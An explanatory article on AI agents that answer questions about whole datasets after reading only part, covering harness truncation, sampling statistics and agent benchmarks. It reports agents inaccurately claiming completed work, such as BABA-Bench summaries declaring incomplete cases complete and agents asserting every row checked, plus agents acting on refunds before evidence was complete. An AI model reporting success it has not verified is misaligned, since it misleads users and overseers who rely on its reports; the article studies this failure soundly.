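# AI agents that answer after reading only part of the data

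## How an agent reads a file, and when an answer is premature

A language-model agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop until it gives a final answer. People give these agents spreadsheets, logs and folders of reports, and many of their questions concern all of the material, such as how many customers there are, whether every invoice has a date, or which order was the largest. The first page is rarely enough to answer them. Yet agents sometimes print the first rows of a dataset, or open only a few of the files they received, and then submit an answer about everything. This is called premature submission. The term needs careful definition because competent data work also tends to begin with a look at the first few rows.

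### The loop

A model on its own only writes text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the program around the model that sends it a request, reads the reply, carries out any actions specified in it, sends back the results and repeats. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex puts the user's request into a prompt with instructions and a list of tools. The model then produces either a message or a tool call, such as a shell command that lists a directory. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This continues until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

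That basic loop doesn't test whether the work is finished. *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide to a kit for building agents on its models, describes the same stopping rule, in which a response without tool calls ends the loop and its text becomes the result. An agent therefore submits its answer by writing prose instead of another tool call, and the harness accepts it however few calls the agent has made. Some harnesses instead have the model call a finishing tool, which allows a check before the loop ends. Joshi's example is checking whether background jobs are still running, which wouldn't detect unread rows.

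### Why the first look is partial

For example, a user gives an agent a payments file of 10,000 rows and asks whether every payment was approved. The rows are sorted by date, and one column gives the status of each payment. The first 100 rows are all approved, but ten payments after row 8,000 are unapproved.

At fifty characters a row, the payments file is half a million characters long, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). A model's context window is the number of tokens it can use in one call, and Bolin points out that the window has to hold the model's output as well as its input. The file would fill half of the 400,000-token window used in an experiment in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026). It is about six times the size of the 32,000-token window that *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig,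 2025) gave to three models.

Many harnesses would return only a small part of the file anyway. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the file-reading tool returns the first page of a file that is too long, with a "PARTIAL view" notice showing how much the model received and how to request more. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, when a successful shell command prints more than roughly 30,000 characters, the model receives a short preview from the start of the output and the path of a file that holds the rest. The reading tool in LangChain's *READ_FILE_TOOL_DESCRIPTION* returns up to 100 lines by default, and the description recommends scanning that many lines to learn a large file's structure. For the payments file, that scan would return a header and 99 approved payments. Some users try to override such limits. In its *Gemini-CLI Specific Directives*, the Chromium browser project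 instructs Google's command-line agent to set the reading tool's limit to 20,000 every time.

The limits are useful because a huge output would fill the context and crowd out everything else. Joshi describes two options for a harness builder: truncate the output, which is simple but loses the rest, or save it to a file and send a preview, which loses nothing but leaves the model to fetch the remainder itself. Either way, the model usually sees the head of the file first, which is the oldest part if the file is sorted by date.

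### Two agents and one file

Suppose one agent prints 100 rows of the payments file, finds "approved" in each, and answers that every payment was approved. Another agent prints five rows to learn the column names. It then writes a short script that counts every payment in the file by status, and reports that ten are not approved.

The agent with the right answer looked at fewer rows but computed over more. A row is in context if its contents have reached the model as text, and processed if code run by the agent has computed over it, whether or not the model received it. The first agent had 100 rows in context and processed none. Its code may well have loaded the entire file to print the top of it, but loading a row doesn't count as processing it. The second agent had five rows in context and processed 10,000, so judging the two by how much they had read would favor the one with the wrong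 answer.

An agent can also have the rows in context and still answer wrongly. Roig reviewed 900 traces, which are full records of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. In one task, the agent had to report the number of customers in a CSV file and their exact average age. Granite 4 Small, an IBM model, failed in all 30 runs that Roig sampled because it read the file as text and estimated the figures when it could have run Python. On a related task with several files, the same model succeeded in two of 30 runs. In one of those two, it worked much like the second agent above, reading five lines to see how the file was laid out and then using a script for the arithmetic.

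A single printout can combine a few rows of a file with statistics computed from all of them. *DS-STAR* (2025), which presents a data-science agent, includes a description of a table with 73,212 rows and 154 columns. The description has slots for the first five rows, the last three, summary statistics, and the number of distinct values in each column. At most eight rows could reach the model that way, but the statistics draw on all 73,212. In the payments file, a count of distinct values would likewise show more than one status, even if none of the ten unapproved rows were printed.

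Some systems build this division of labour into their design. *GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that answers questions about a table. One agent previews the first twenty rows and writes a compact description of the columns, with their meaning, data types and sample values. Several coding agents then work from that description in parallel, each writing a Python script and running it on the table itself. Twenty rows are normally enough to learn what a column is for, but they are a less reliable guide to the values it can take. A twenty-row preview of the payments file would contain a single status, so the agent would have to guess the others. A script that searched for "declined" would find nothing if the file used "rejected", whereas a script that counted everything other than "approved" would find all ten. A short preview can therefore lead to a wrong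 answer even when the agent computes over every row, but the cause is a bad query rather than stopping early.

### Three conditions

An agent's answer is premature when it depends on data that the agent has neither seen nor processed, the agent could have reached that data, and it committed to the answer anyway. An answer does not depend on unseen data if the agent's existing observations settle it or bound its error as tightly as the task requires. A single unapproved payment at row 40 would settle the user's question with 9,960 rows unread, but 100 approved payments at the top of the file would not, because a later payment, such as the one at row 8,001, could still be unapproved.

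Researchers use several similar terms, but not all of them mean this. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the required end conditions hold, and tests for it by checking whether the final output contains what the task required, such as an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. The first agent could pass that test by filling in every field. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses "premature commitment" to mean settling early on one interpretation in a way that prevents useful revision, and looks for this in the model's internal states across repeated runs. An agent could commit too soon and still process every row, or it could answer after 100 rows without having committed to an interpretation early. The closest term is "premature unsupported termination", from Liu's *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026). Liu argues that the usual signals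 for stopping (the model declares itself done, or another model finds the answer plausible) do not show which observation supports which claim, or whether the evidence covers what the user asked about. The answer based on 100 rows has the same problem. The three conditions also cover whether the agent could have done better.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether an agent's answer was premature. A user of Glean, a workplace search and assistant product, built an agent to look up values in a spreadsheet. The agent often considered only the first 100 rows, as its running commentary showed. Suspecting a size limit, the user converted the workbook to a CSV file of less than a megabyte, but the agent still stopped at about row 100. Glean's *Technical overview* describes a feature that offers a way to reach the remaining rows by writing Python and running it on uploaded or tagged spreadsheets.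 But Glean's *Analyze data*, the manual for a Python tool that the company now marks as legacy, warns that Glean may truncate indexed spreadsheet content before it reaches the tool. The agent's answers were premature if it had the complete file and could run code on it, but not if it received an extract that ended at row 100, in which case no better decision by the model would have helped. The user's account doesn't show which of these happened.

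In a similar case, the user did find the cause. *Copilot Studio Agent will not read entire data set in Excel* (Prisbrey, 2025) describes an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio that was told to read a whole file of about 2,000 lines but processed only nine or ten. Prisbrey cut the file to 25 rows, and the agent still processed only the first ten. Prisbrey reported that unpublished agents get only a limited extract of the data. Knowing this doesn't help the person asking the question, but the remedy is a platform setting, and training or prompting the model to be more thorough would not have fixed the problem.

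### Hard cases

Previewing a file only for orientation is not premature, since the agent has not yet answered anything. A careful analysis can start by printing the first five rows, but a careless one may read nothing more, so judging the preview requires checking what the agent did next.

Matters are less clear when a tool cuts its output without notice. Sehgal and colleagues studied an agent that diagnoses faults from recordings of a Linux system's activity. Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before they reached the model, although the largest prompt took up only 5.75% of the context window. In one recording from a production-scale system, the cut removed all 128 records of the kind that would have pointed to the fault. An agent in that position may have asked for everything and received what looked like everything. It "could have reached the data" only technically,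 and it seems fairer to blame the harness. If the output carries a notice like Claude Code's, the agent no longer has that excuse. The agent in the study falls between these two cases, because it got no notice but each cut left the result as visibly broken JSON (a structured text format), which is at least a hint.

Agents often respond to hints. When Sehgal and colleagues put the cut back into a repaired harness, the agent made a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53, and still named the culprit in all 15 runs. It could work around the missing data because the culprit was the busiest process in the recording and also showed up in other results. On the production-scale recording, where the agent had no other independent way to spot the faulty service, it was right in none of five runs with the cut and three of six without it. The numbers are small, and Sehgal and colleagues do not claim the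 results prove that the cut caused the agent's wider pattern of errors.

The harness's wording of the notice may also matter. *TurnCost* (2026) found 518 truncated outputs among 56,164 tool outputs from coding agents. For 468 of these, the harness added advice on how to recover, and the agents' next action narrowed the query 76.9% of the time and ended the run once. The other 50 had only a bare marker, and agents narrowed the query after 44.0% of them. Narrowing makes sense when an agent is looking for one function in a large code base. It helps less with a question about all 10,000 payments, because the agent needs the part that the harness left out.

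An agent may also run out of rounds before it finishes reading. Suppose it reads the payments file 100 rows at a time, with a cap of twenty rounds, as in Roig's tests. Even if it spent every round reading, it would stop at row 2,000, well before the unapproved payments. Since it can't read any further, it has not submitted prematurely if it reports 2,000 approved payments and 8,000 unchecked ones. The cap doesn't excuse reporting that every payment was approved, because the agent could have stated how far it got, and one script in the first round would have covered the file. Harnesses can help by distinguishing runs that finish from runs that hit a limit. Joshi warns that without a recorded reason, a turn that finished looks the same as one that stopped before finishing. Anthropic's agent kit sets no cap on rounds or spending by default, but if a developer sets one and the agent hits it,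 the run ends with its own error label.

A user who asks for a quick impression of the payments file has accepted a lower standard of evidence, so the agent can read less of the file, but its answer should claim only what it has checked. It could answer "the first 100 are all approved, and I have not checked the rest", but not "every payment was approved", because that includes unread rows that the user never said to ignore.

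A premature answer can be correct. Suppose somebody had approved the last ten payments as well. The first agent would print the same 100 rows and give the same answer, which would now be correct. The answer would still be premature, because nothing the agent did could have distinguished this file from the original. A user with only one file to check might reasonably not care, but a user who relies on the agent every month will eventually give it a file with unapproved payments in the rows it doesn't print.

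## What a claim about every row requires

How much of a file an agent has to check depends on what it claims. If a file lists 10,000 payments and the user asks whether any were declined, the agent can answer "yes" after finding one declined payment. To answer "no", it has to check all 10,000, because any row it skipped could be a declined payment. The claim "every payment was approved" also requires checking every row, though a single unapproved payment is enough to refute it.

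The table below gives the fewest rows that could settle some common claims about a 10,000-row file. In each case, the agent knows the file's length but, unless otherwise stated, nothing about the rows it hasn't covered.

| Claim | Fewest rows that can prove it | Fewest rows that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some row has X | 1 | 10,000 |
| Every row has X | 10,000 | 1 |
| Most rows have X | 5,001 | 5,000 |
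| At least ten rows have X | 10 | 9,991 |
| Exactly ten rows have X | 10,000 | 11 |
| The mean amount is 40 | 10,000 | 801, if amounts lie between 0 and 500 |
| The largest amount is 480 | 10,000 | 1 |
| No two rows share a payment number | 10,000 | 2 |

An exact count requires checking every row, because a single unchecked row could turn ten into eleven. Proving "at least ten" takes much less work and may be all the user needs, for instance if ten unapproved payments trigger an audit. "Most" means more than half, so if there are 10,000 payments, an agent can confirm that most were approved once it has found 5,001 approved ones. It can also stop after finding 5,000 unapproved ones, because at most half could then be approved.

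A claimed mean of 40 over 10,000 payments implies a total of 400,000. If no amount can be negative, finding 801 payments of 500 is enough to disprove the claim, because they add up to more than that total. One payment of 490 disproves a claimed maximum of 480, but if the true maximum is lower than 480, the agent has to read every row to find that out.

A claim about only some of the rows can still require the agent to check all of them. "Every declined payment was refunded" concerns only the declined payments, which may be few, but the agent can't identify them without checking the other rows too. For each row, it has to confirm that the payment either was not declined or was refunded.

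### Certificates

Complexity theorists call a set of entries that settles a question a certificate. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (Kayal, Laplante and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a partial assignment of the input that gives the same answer however the rest is filled in. Each input has a smallest certificate, and the certificate complexity of a question is the size of the largest of these. *Certificate complexity and symmetry of nested canalizing functions* (2021) credits the idea to the computer scientist Noam Nisan.

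The standard example is the OR function, which asks whether at least one of n bits is 1. Buhrman and de Wolf (2002), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, point out that one 1 is enough to prove a "yes", but proving a "no" requires reading all n bits. The certificate complexity of OR is the larger of these two figures, n. For data work it is more useful to report the two figures separately, as the table does.

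A certificate measures how much of the input is needed to prove an answer, but finding that proof can take far more reading. Arora and Barak (2006) show this in *Decision Trees* with an imaginary adversary who fills in the input as the algorithm reads it. The adversary answers 0 to each of the first n − 1 queries, so the OR of the bits still depends on the last one. In the payments file, the adversary would mark the first 9,999 payments the agent read as approved, whatever their order, and the agent still wouldn't know whether the file contained an unapproved payment. Two possible files would match everything the agent had read but give opposite answers, and test files built in pairs use the same idea.

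Finding an answer can require reading many more rows than proving it. Suppose the 10,000 payments belong to 100 customers with 100 payments each, and the user asks whether every customer has at least one approved payment. One approved payment from each customer, 100 rows in all, proves a "yes", and 100 unapproved payments from a single customer prove a "no". Buhrman and de Wolf discuss a function with this structure, whose certificates have only √n of its n entries. Yet an adversary who decides each payment's status as it is read can force any method to read all 10,000 rows. The adversary leaves every payment unapproved until the last one read for each customer, so the answer depends on the final row. No wider gap is possible for yes-or-no questions defined on every possible input, because Arora and Barak prove that the number of reads never has to exceed the square of the certificate complexity,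 which here is 100 squared, or 10,000.

Certificates are therefore most useful to whoever checks the answer. In *Week 5*, a set of lecture notes on query complexity, Jeffery (2025) describes a certificate as a set of positions to check to know the answer. If an agent reports an unapproved payment at row 8,001, the user only has to check that row. But if it reports "all approved", the user has to check every row to confirm the answer, even if the agent has already read them all.

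### What a known order changes

The table's figures are lower if the agent knows something about the rows it hasn't read, because that knowledge limits what those rows could contain. If the file were sorted by amount, the last row would contain the maximum. The file is sorted by date, so an agent can find the first payment in June with about 14 lookups, halving the range each time, and use that row's position to work out how many payments came before June. If a database rule rejects any payment with a repeated number, the agent can answer the question about duplicates without reading any rows.

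But the agent needs a good reason to believe the rows are sorted. That is also a claim about the whole file, and confirming it exactly requires comparing every neighbouring pair of rows. *Sublinear Algorithms* (Raskhodnikova, 2025) gives a test that needs fewer reads, and for a fixed tolerance their number grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The test distinguishes sorted lists from lists that are far from sorted, so a list with one row out of place can pass, and that row might hold the largest payment. An agent that has only seen 100 ascending amounts at the top of a file has even weaker grounds for taking the last row as the maximum.

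### Random rows

An agent that can't read every row can draw rows at random. If a file has N rows, k of them bad, and the agent draws m different rows, the chance that it misses every bad row is C(N − k, m) / C(N, m), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top of the fraction counts the samples with only good rows, and the bottom counts all possible samples. This is a case of the hypergeometric distribution, which *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* applies to infected animals in a shipment.

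For the payments file, N is 10,000, k is 10 and m is 100, and the formula gives about 90%. So even an agent that sampled 100 rows properly would usually find nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten unapproved payments, it would need about 2,600 random rows. The number depends heavily on how common the bad rows are:

| Bad rows among 10,000 | Chance that 100 random rows miss them all | Random rows for a 95% chance of catching one |
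|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 90% | 2,588 |
| 100 | 36% | 294 |
| 1,000 | below 0.01% | 29 |

The last row has a counterpart in animal health. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes surveys for African swine fever in Timor-Leste. The planned sample for one island was 29 out of a population of 5,000, which was enough because the survey was designed to detect infection in 10% of the population. Someone who treated "about 30 samples" as a general rule and applied it to the payments file would miss the unapproved payments about 97% of the time.

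Duplicates are even harder to catch by random sampling, since the sample has to include both copies. If one payment number appears twice in the file, a sample of 100 rows will include both copies about once in 10,000 tries. A 95% chance of catching the duplicate requires sampling roughly 9,750 rows, so it is simpler to check the whole file.

The agent doesn't know how many rows are bad, so it has to estimate how many could be, given a clean sample. By the rule of three, if n random rows are all clean, we can be about 95% confident that no more than 3/n of all the rows are bad. If a share p of the rows is bad, the probability that n random rows are all clean is about (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons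 who have not yet seen a particular complication, and limit it to samples of more than 30. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, calculates that an event absent from 100 people could still occur in up to 3% of cases, and one absent from 1,000 people in up to 0.3%.

If 100 random rows from the payments file are all clean, about 3% of the file, or 300 payments, could still be unapproved. If 1,000 are clean, about 30 could be. These limits are set at 95% confidence, meaning that if more than 3% of the payments were unapproved, a random sample of 100 would be clean less than 5% of the time. According to *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, when every test in a planned sample is negative, investigators may conclude with a measurable level of confidence that the prevalence is below a chosen threshold. A sample can therefore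 support the claim "Fewer than 3% of payments are unapproved, with 95% confidence", but "Every payment was approved" requires checking every row.

Epidemiologists have little choice but to accept this limit. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that absolute proof of freedom from infection would require testing every individual with a perfect test, and that neither full testing nor a perfect test is available. But an agent with a status column and a working Python tool can test every row in one script, and reading "approved" in a cell is nearly a perfect test.

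### Why the head doesn't count as a sample

These calculations don't apply when an agent reads only the first 100 rows. The formula assumes every set of 100 rows is equally likely to be chosen, but this agent gets the same 100 each time. If all ten unapproved payments come after row 8,000, it misses them every time, while a random sample misses them nine times in ten. The rule of three doesn't apply either, so finding no bad rows in the first 100 doesn't set an upper limit on the share of bad rows in the rest.

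The first rows of a file may not represent the rest, because files are often sorted by something related to the question. In a file sorted by date, the last rows are the newest payments, which may not have been approved yet. Older payments at the top have had more time to be corrected. An agent that reads only the first rows could therefore find no problems in many files, report that every payment was approved, and be wrong about most of them.

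Reading more rows from the top doesn't reliably fix the problem. An agent that read the first 8,000 rows would have covered 80% of the file and found no unapproved payments. If it had drawn the same number at random, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in ten million. *Missing data as data* argues that when 99% of a city's people report no burglaries, this is stronger evidence that there were none than the same report from 10%, though neither is conclusive. That is reasonable if the 1% who didn't report resemble everyone else. In a sorted file, the rows at the end can differ systematically from those at the start, so the percentage of rows read is, by itself, a poor guide to the error.

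Drawing 100 random rows takes one line of code and no more context than printing the first 100. It would be good enough for many questions, but it is still a poor way to answer one about every payment, because it has a 10% chance of finding the problem.

### Bounding a mean

A claim about a mean depends less on reading every row, because a few unread rows can change the mean only by a limited amount if the amounts have known limits. Suppose every payment in a file of 10,000 rows lies between 0 and 500, and the first 100 rows average 40, for a total of 4,000. The 9,900 unread rows could add anything from 0 to 4,950,000, so the full mean lies between 0.4 and 495.4.

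That statement is true of the whole file, whatever the order of the rows, but it's nearly useless. In general, the width of the interval is the share of rows not covered multiplied by the range of possible values. To narrow the interval to 10, the agent would have to cover 9,800 rows. Without an upper limit on payments, the mean would have no upper limit either.

A random sample of 100 rows gives a much better estimate than the first 100 rows. If the random sample had an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 50, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 30 to 50. The agent reads the same number of rows either way, so the improvement comes entirely from how it chooses them. An agent that prints the first 100 rows and reports "the average payment is about 40" is claiming this precision without having drawn a random sample.

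Rare large values can make the mean of even a random sample badly wrong. Suppose payments have no upper limit, and a table holds 9,990 payments that average 40 and ten of 500,000 each. The true mean is about 540. A random sample of 100 rows has about a 90% chance of missing all ten large payments, in which case it would give a mean near 40 with a narrow confidence interval. Before trusting a sampled mean, the agent should therefore check for such values by making one pass over the column to find its maximum.

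### When a partial look is enough

Database researchers have studied this trade-off for decades under the name approximate query processing, in which the user accepts some error in return for a faster or cheaper answer. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (Kang, 2025) surveys methods for text, images and video. Some of the systems it covers let users state how much error they will tolerate. For example, a user can ask for an estimate of the share of positive reviews that is within 0.02 of the true share, with 95% confidence. About 2,400 random rows are enough for that, even in a table with a billion rows.

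The tolerance has to fit the question. In the payments file, ten unapproved payments are 0.1% of the rows, so an estimate of zero would meet a tolerance of two percentage points. That would justify answering "roughly 0% are unapproved", but not "none are unapproved", which is false. Kang also describes relative targets, such as an answer within 5% of the true value. An estimate of the number of unapproved payments would then have to fall between 9.5 and 10.5, which in practice requires counting them all.

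The simplest method is to sample uniformly and compute a confidence interval. Stratified sampling instead divides the table into non-overlapping groups and samples from each. If the rows within each group all had the same value, one row per group would be enough. Otherwise, as Kang explains, the best plan is to sample a larger share of the rows in groups whose values vary more. The agent can first estimate that variation from a small pilot sample.

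Stratifying the payments file by date would guarantee that the agent reads some rows after row 8,000. But ten random rows from each block of 1,000 would still miss every unapproved payment about 90% of the time, much like an ordinary random sample. If the agent had reason to suspect recent payments and took all 100 rows from the last 2,000, the chance of a miss would fall to about 60%. Stratification helps when the agent knows which part of the file to suspect, but even then it can't prove that every payment was approved.

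Sampling makes more sense when each row takes a lot of work to judge. Suppose the file contains 10,000 written complaints instead of payments, and the user wants to know what share of them ask for a refund. A keyword search can process every complaint quickly but makes mistakes, while a language model is more accurate but takes more computation. The agent can run the search on all 10,000 and have the model read a random sample. If "refund" turns up more often in the sample than in the whole file, the sample probably contains too many refund requests, so the agent lowers its estimate. Statisticians call the keyword result a control variate. If its correlation with the model's judgment is ρ, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.9 reduces the necessary sample to about a fifth. Kang reports savings of up to five times over plain random sampling in counting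 cars in video.

Approximation makes sense when an exact answer would be expensive. Using figures from 2022, Kang compares ways to analyse a month of video from 100 traffic cameras. A commercial machine-learning service would have cost about $18 million, while an ordinary database query over similar data would have cost about four cents. The payments question is an ordinary query, so there's little reason to sample.

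Some questions don't suit sampling at any practical sample size. A request to list the unapproved payments is a selection query, which returns a set of rows. Kang's example is ecologists looking for hummingbird visits in more than ten terabytes of video, where the visits take up less than 0.1% of the footage. Uniform sampling can't guarantee finding them. In the payments file, where 0.1% of the payments are unapproved, a random sample of 100 rows has only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

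With written complaints, reading every one may not prove the claim either, because the model can misread them. If it recognises a threat of legal action 90% of the time, and exactly one complaint contains such a threat, there's a 10% chance that it will read the entire file and miss it. Veterinary researchers face the same problem with imperfect tests. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method that allows for both missed infections and false alarms when calculating how many animals to test.

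"Most" is usually the easiest claim to support with a sample. The University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a course on computational complexity, gives the example of election polling, where a random sample typically reveals the winner unless the result is very close. Proving that most payments were approved takes 5,001 rows, but if 95 out of 100 random rows are approved, the chance that the true share is half or less is negligible. An agent may therefore be justified in saying "most" on evidence that falls far short of "every", provided that it distinguishes between the two claims.

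### Language models on "all", "some" and "most"

In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models distinguish quantifiers such as "all" and "most". They treated each quantifier as a relation between two sets of rows. "All R are S" requires every row in R to be in S, "some" requires at least one, "no" requires none, and "most" requires more than half. The researchers had GPT-5.5 generate 100 tables of 15 rows each, on subjects such as health care and sports. Four open-weight models then wrote up to 20 statements about each table. Each model wrote Python code to check its own statements, using the column names but not the values.

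The checkers judged 48.7% of the statements by Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, to be true, compared with 71.3% for Llama 3.1 70B, 87.3% for GPT-OSS 20B and 93.8% for GPT-OSS 120B. The models were given the full tables, and their statements collectively referred to at least 92% of the rows, so they had not stopped after the first few. Llama 3.1 8B covered 95% of the rows and still got about half of its statements wrong.

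A claim can be true of a table's first few rows but false of the whole table. For a sample table of 15 patients, GPT-OSS 120B wrote that all patients aged 70 or older have cholesterol above 230. This is true of the first five rows, where the only patient in that age range has a level of 245, but the seventh row lists a 76-year-old with a level of 179. The model also wrote that most patients older than 60 have cholesterol above 200. This holds for two of the three such patients in the first five rows, but for only three of the six in the full table, which is not a majority. The model's checker rejected both statements. These errors are not enough to infer that the model relied on the top rows, because the checker found the model's other 18 statements about the table to be true.

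The checkers also made mistakes. Eida and colleagues had people judge the statements for 30 tables per model and found that the code agreed with them 91.2% of the time overall, ranging from 79.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 97.5% for GPT-OSS 120B. In 172 of the 211 disagreements, the checker had rejected a statement that people judged true. Part of Llama 3.1 8B's low score therefore comes from checking errors, although people still judged only 56.3% of its sampled statements to be true. The tables were small and tidy, and the models were well behind the best of 2026, so the percentages don't carry over to current agents and are less informative than the errors themselves.

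Llama 3.1 8B's code sometimes treated "most" as if it meant "all". One statement was that most employees had a performance rating of 4.0 or higher. Only one employee was below that, at 3.8, but the code counted that row as a violation and marked the statement false. Another statement was that at least one corn farm used less than 645 kg of fertilizer. The code found a farm that used 611 kg, which proves the statement, but reported it as a violation. Both times, the code processed the whole table but tested a different claim from the one in the statement.

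## Knowing when the evidence is sufficient

After printing 100 approved payments, an agent has to choose between answering and making another call. If it answers while unread rows could still change the answer, it may be wrong. It can also keep looking when nothing it finds could matter, for example by paging through the file 100 rows at a time after it has already counted every payment by status. The extra calls take time and money, and an agent that keeps making them may hit a limit and never answer.

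*DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, counts evidence as sufficient when it leaves only one possible answer, much as a certificate does. That definition ignores the effort of gathering evidence. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for it by treating each step as a choice between continuing and terminating. The reward for a correct answer at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is at most 1, so with γ = 0.95 each extra step takes 5% off the value of a correct answer. Suppose half of the user's monthly files have an unapproved payment somewhere below the first 100 rows. Answering "all approved" now would be right half the time and is worth 0.5. Running one script over the whole file and then answering is worth 0.95, so the agent should run it. After that, another check would lower the value by 5% without improving the answer. To make this comparison, the agent has to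 know how likely the unread rows are to change its answer, and models are poor at estimating their own chance of success.

Counting steps doesn't reveal either mistake. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, warns that a short run can be an early failure or a quick success. The agent that counted the payments by status, for example, needed only two calls. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to know what evidence the agent had when it stopped.

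### Evidence states in SeekBench

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a benchmark that tracks whether agents that answer questions by searching know when they have enough evidence. The results of each search get one point if they are clear, meaning they don't mix up several people or films, and another if they contain enough information to answer. The total, 0, 1 or 2, is called the evidence state. Experts labelled 190 traces, and GPT-4.1-mini labelled the 28,493 traces used for the main results.

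A printout of 100 approved payments should be in state 1, because it is clear but insufficient. The labelling model might label it sufficient, however, because its instructions count a result as sufficient if the answer "seems to be present". This standard works better for questions that one passage can answer, such as who won a television contest, than for claims about every row.

An ideal agent would answer in state 2 and never before. Shao and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model, the same model prompted with examples, and four search agents trained from it with reinforcement learning. The trained agents answered more often as the evidence improved. Even in state 2, ASearcher and DeepResearcher answered only about 19–21% of the time and Search-R1 8.5%. These rates are per turn, so they are low mostly because agents searched again when they could have answered. One agent received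 a passage naming the comedian Jack Dee as the winner of the first *Celebrity Big Brother*, kept searching to find out which series the question meant, and eventually answered "Jack Dee".

The benchmark's calibration error combines both mistakes:

CE = Σₖ P(state k) × |P(answer in state k) − ideal rate in state k|

The ideal rate is 0 in states 0 and 1, and 1 in state 2. Suppose an agent spends 50%, 30% and 20% of its turns in the three states and answers on 5%, 10% and 20% of those turns. Its error is 0.025 + 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.215, and most of that comes from hesitating in state 2. The measured errors were nearly the same for all the agents, but the mistakes behind them were not:

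| Agents | Answered without ever reaching state 2 | Reached state 2 but gave no answer | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Prompted with examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |
| Search-R1, one of the trained agents | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |

Search-R1 answered too early less often than the other agents, but it also most often had good evidence and gave no answer. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered with none.

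In an appendix to the same paper, Shao and colleagues write that the trained agents answered before reaching sufficient evidence in 76.5% of traces. This doesn't fit the 35.3% in the table, and the highest rate for any single trained agent was 46.1%. The two figures may have different denominators, but the appendix doesn't define one for the 76.5%. The 35.3% is safer to quote because it has a stated definition and agrees with the results for individual agents. Both figures describe small agents from 2025. Later work has nevertheless repeated the 76.5%, including *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for software documentation.

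### Stopping too soon

Studies from 2026 found early stopping in much stronger models. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson et al., 2026) had agents shop in simulated online stores. Each request had exactly one best product, such as the cheapest laptop that met certain requirements. To be sure it had found the cheapest, an agent had to rule out every other suitable laptop. One version of each store promoted products other than the best one through sponsored slots, rankings and similar devices, and a control version did not.

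The hardest tasks had 2,112 products spread over 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol, working at high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of control runs and in none of the 50 runs with promotion. In all 50, it stopped on page 1 and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best. The control result doesn't prove that the model searched thoroughly, because the control also changed the product order and may have made the best product easy to find. But the model could search further than it did. When the researchers added an optional tool for justifying, before buying, that it had searched enough, its success rate with promotion rose from zero to 66.7%.

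Li and colleagues call this premature search closure. They note that stopping after a few acceptable options is reasonable if the first results are an unbiased sample, but not if someone else controls the order. Sorting a payments file by date has the same effect unintentionally. More reasoning helped in smaller stores of about 70 products, where the same model went from 51.7% at low effort to 90% at high effort despite the promotion. In a store with 88 pages, the model didn't get past the first page even at high effort.

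In Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney's *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents handled simulated cases for patients who needed care. To get someone a walker, for example, the agent had to find out which insurance plan would pay, obtain a prescription and place the order. Fourteen models made 1,974 runs, of which 1,053 missed at least one required outcome. In 744 of those, the agent called the finish tool before finishing the required work. Only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions.

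Almost all of the early finishers had done some of the work, so few had refused the task. Some may have given up, but others reported success. Across all runs, 717 final summaries clearly claimed that the case was complete, but 233 of those runs were incomplete. The agents never saw the list of required outcomes, so they had to work out what was left. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a route known to work, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. For these two models, at least, much of the trouble came from not knowing what remained to be done.

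Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, looked at agents that take actions such as issuing refunds. A program checked whether each agent had established the necessary facts before it acted. To refund a duplicate charge, for instance, it had to confirm that this particular charge was a duplicate and could be refunded. The researchers tested ten combinations of model and harness:

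- In 175 cases, the right response was to investigate and then do nothing. Agents stopped before completing the investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of runs.
- In 131 cases, the right response was to investigate and then take one action. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 37.0% to 66.9% acted before the evidence was complete.

When agents gathered the evidence first, they usually carried out the action correctly, succeeding at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations. Lin and colleagues therefore attribute many of the failures to agents not investigating fully and acting too soon.

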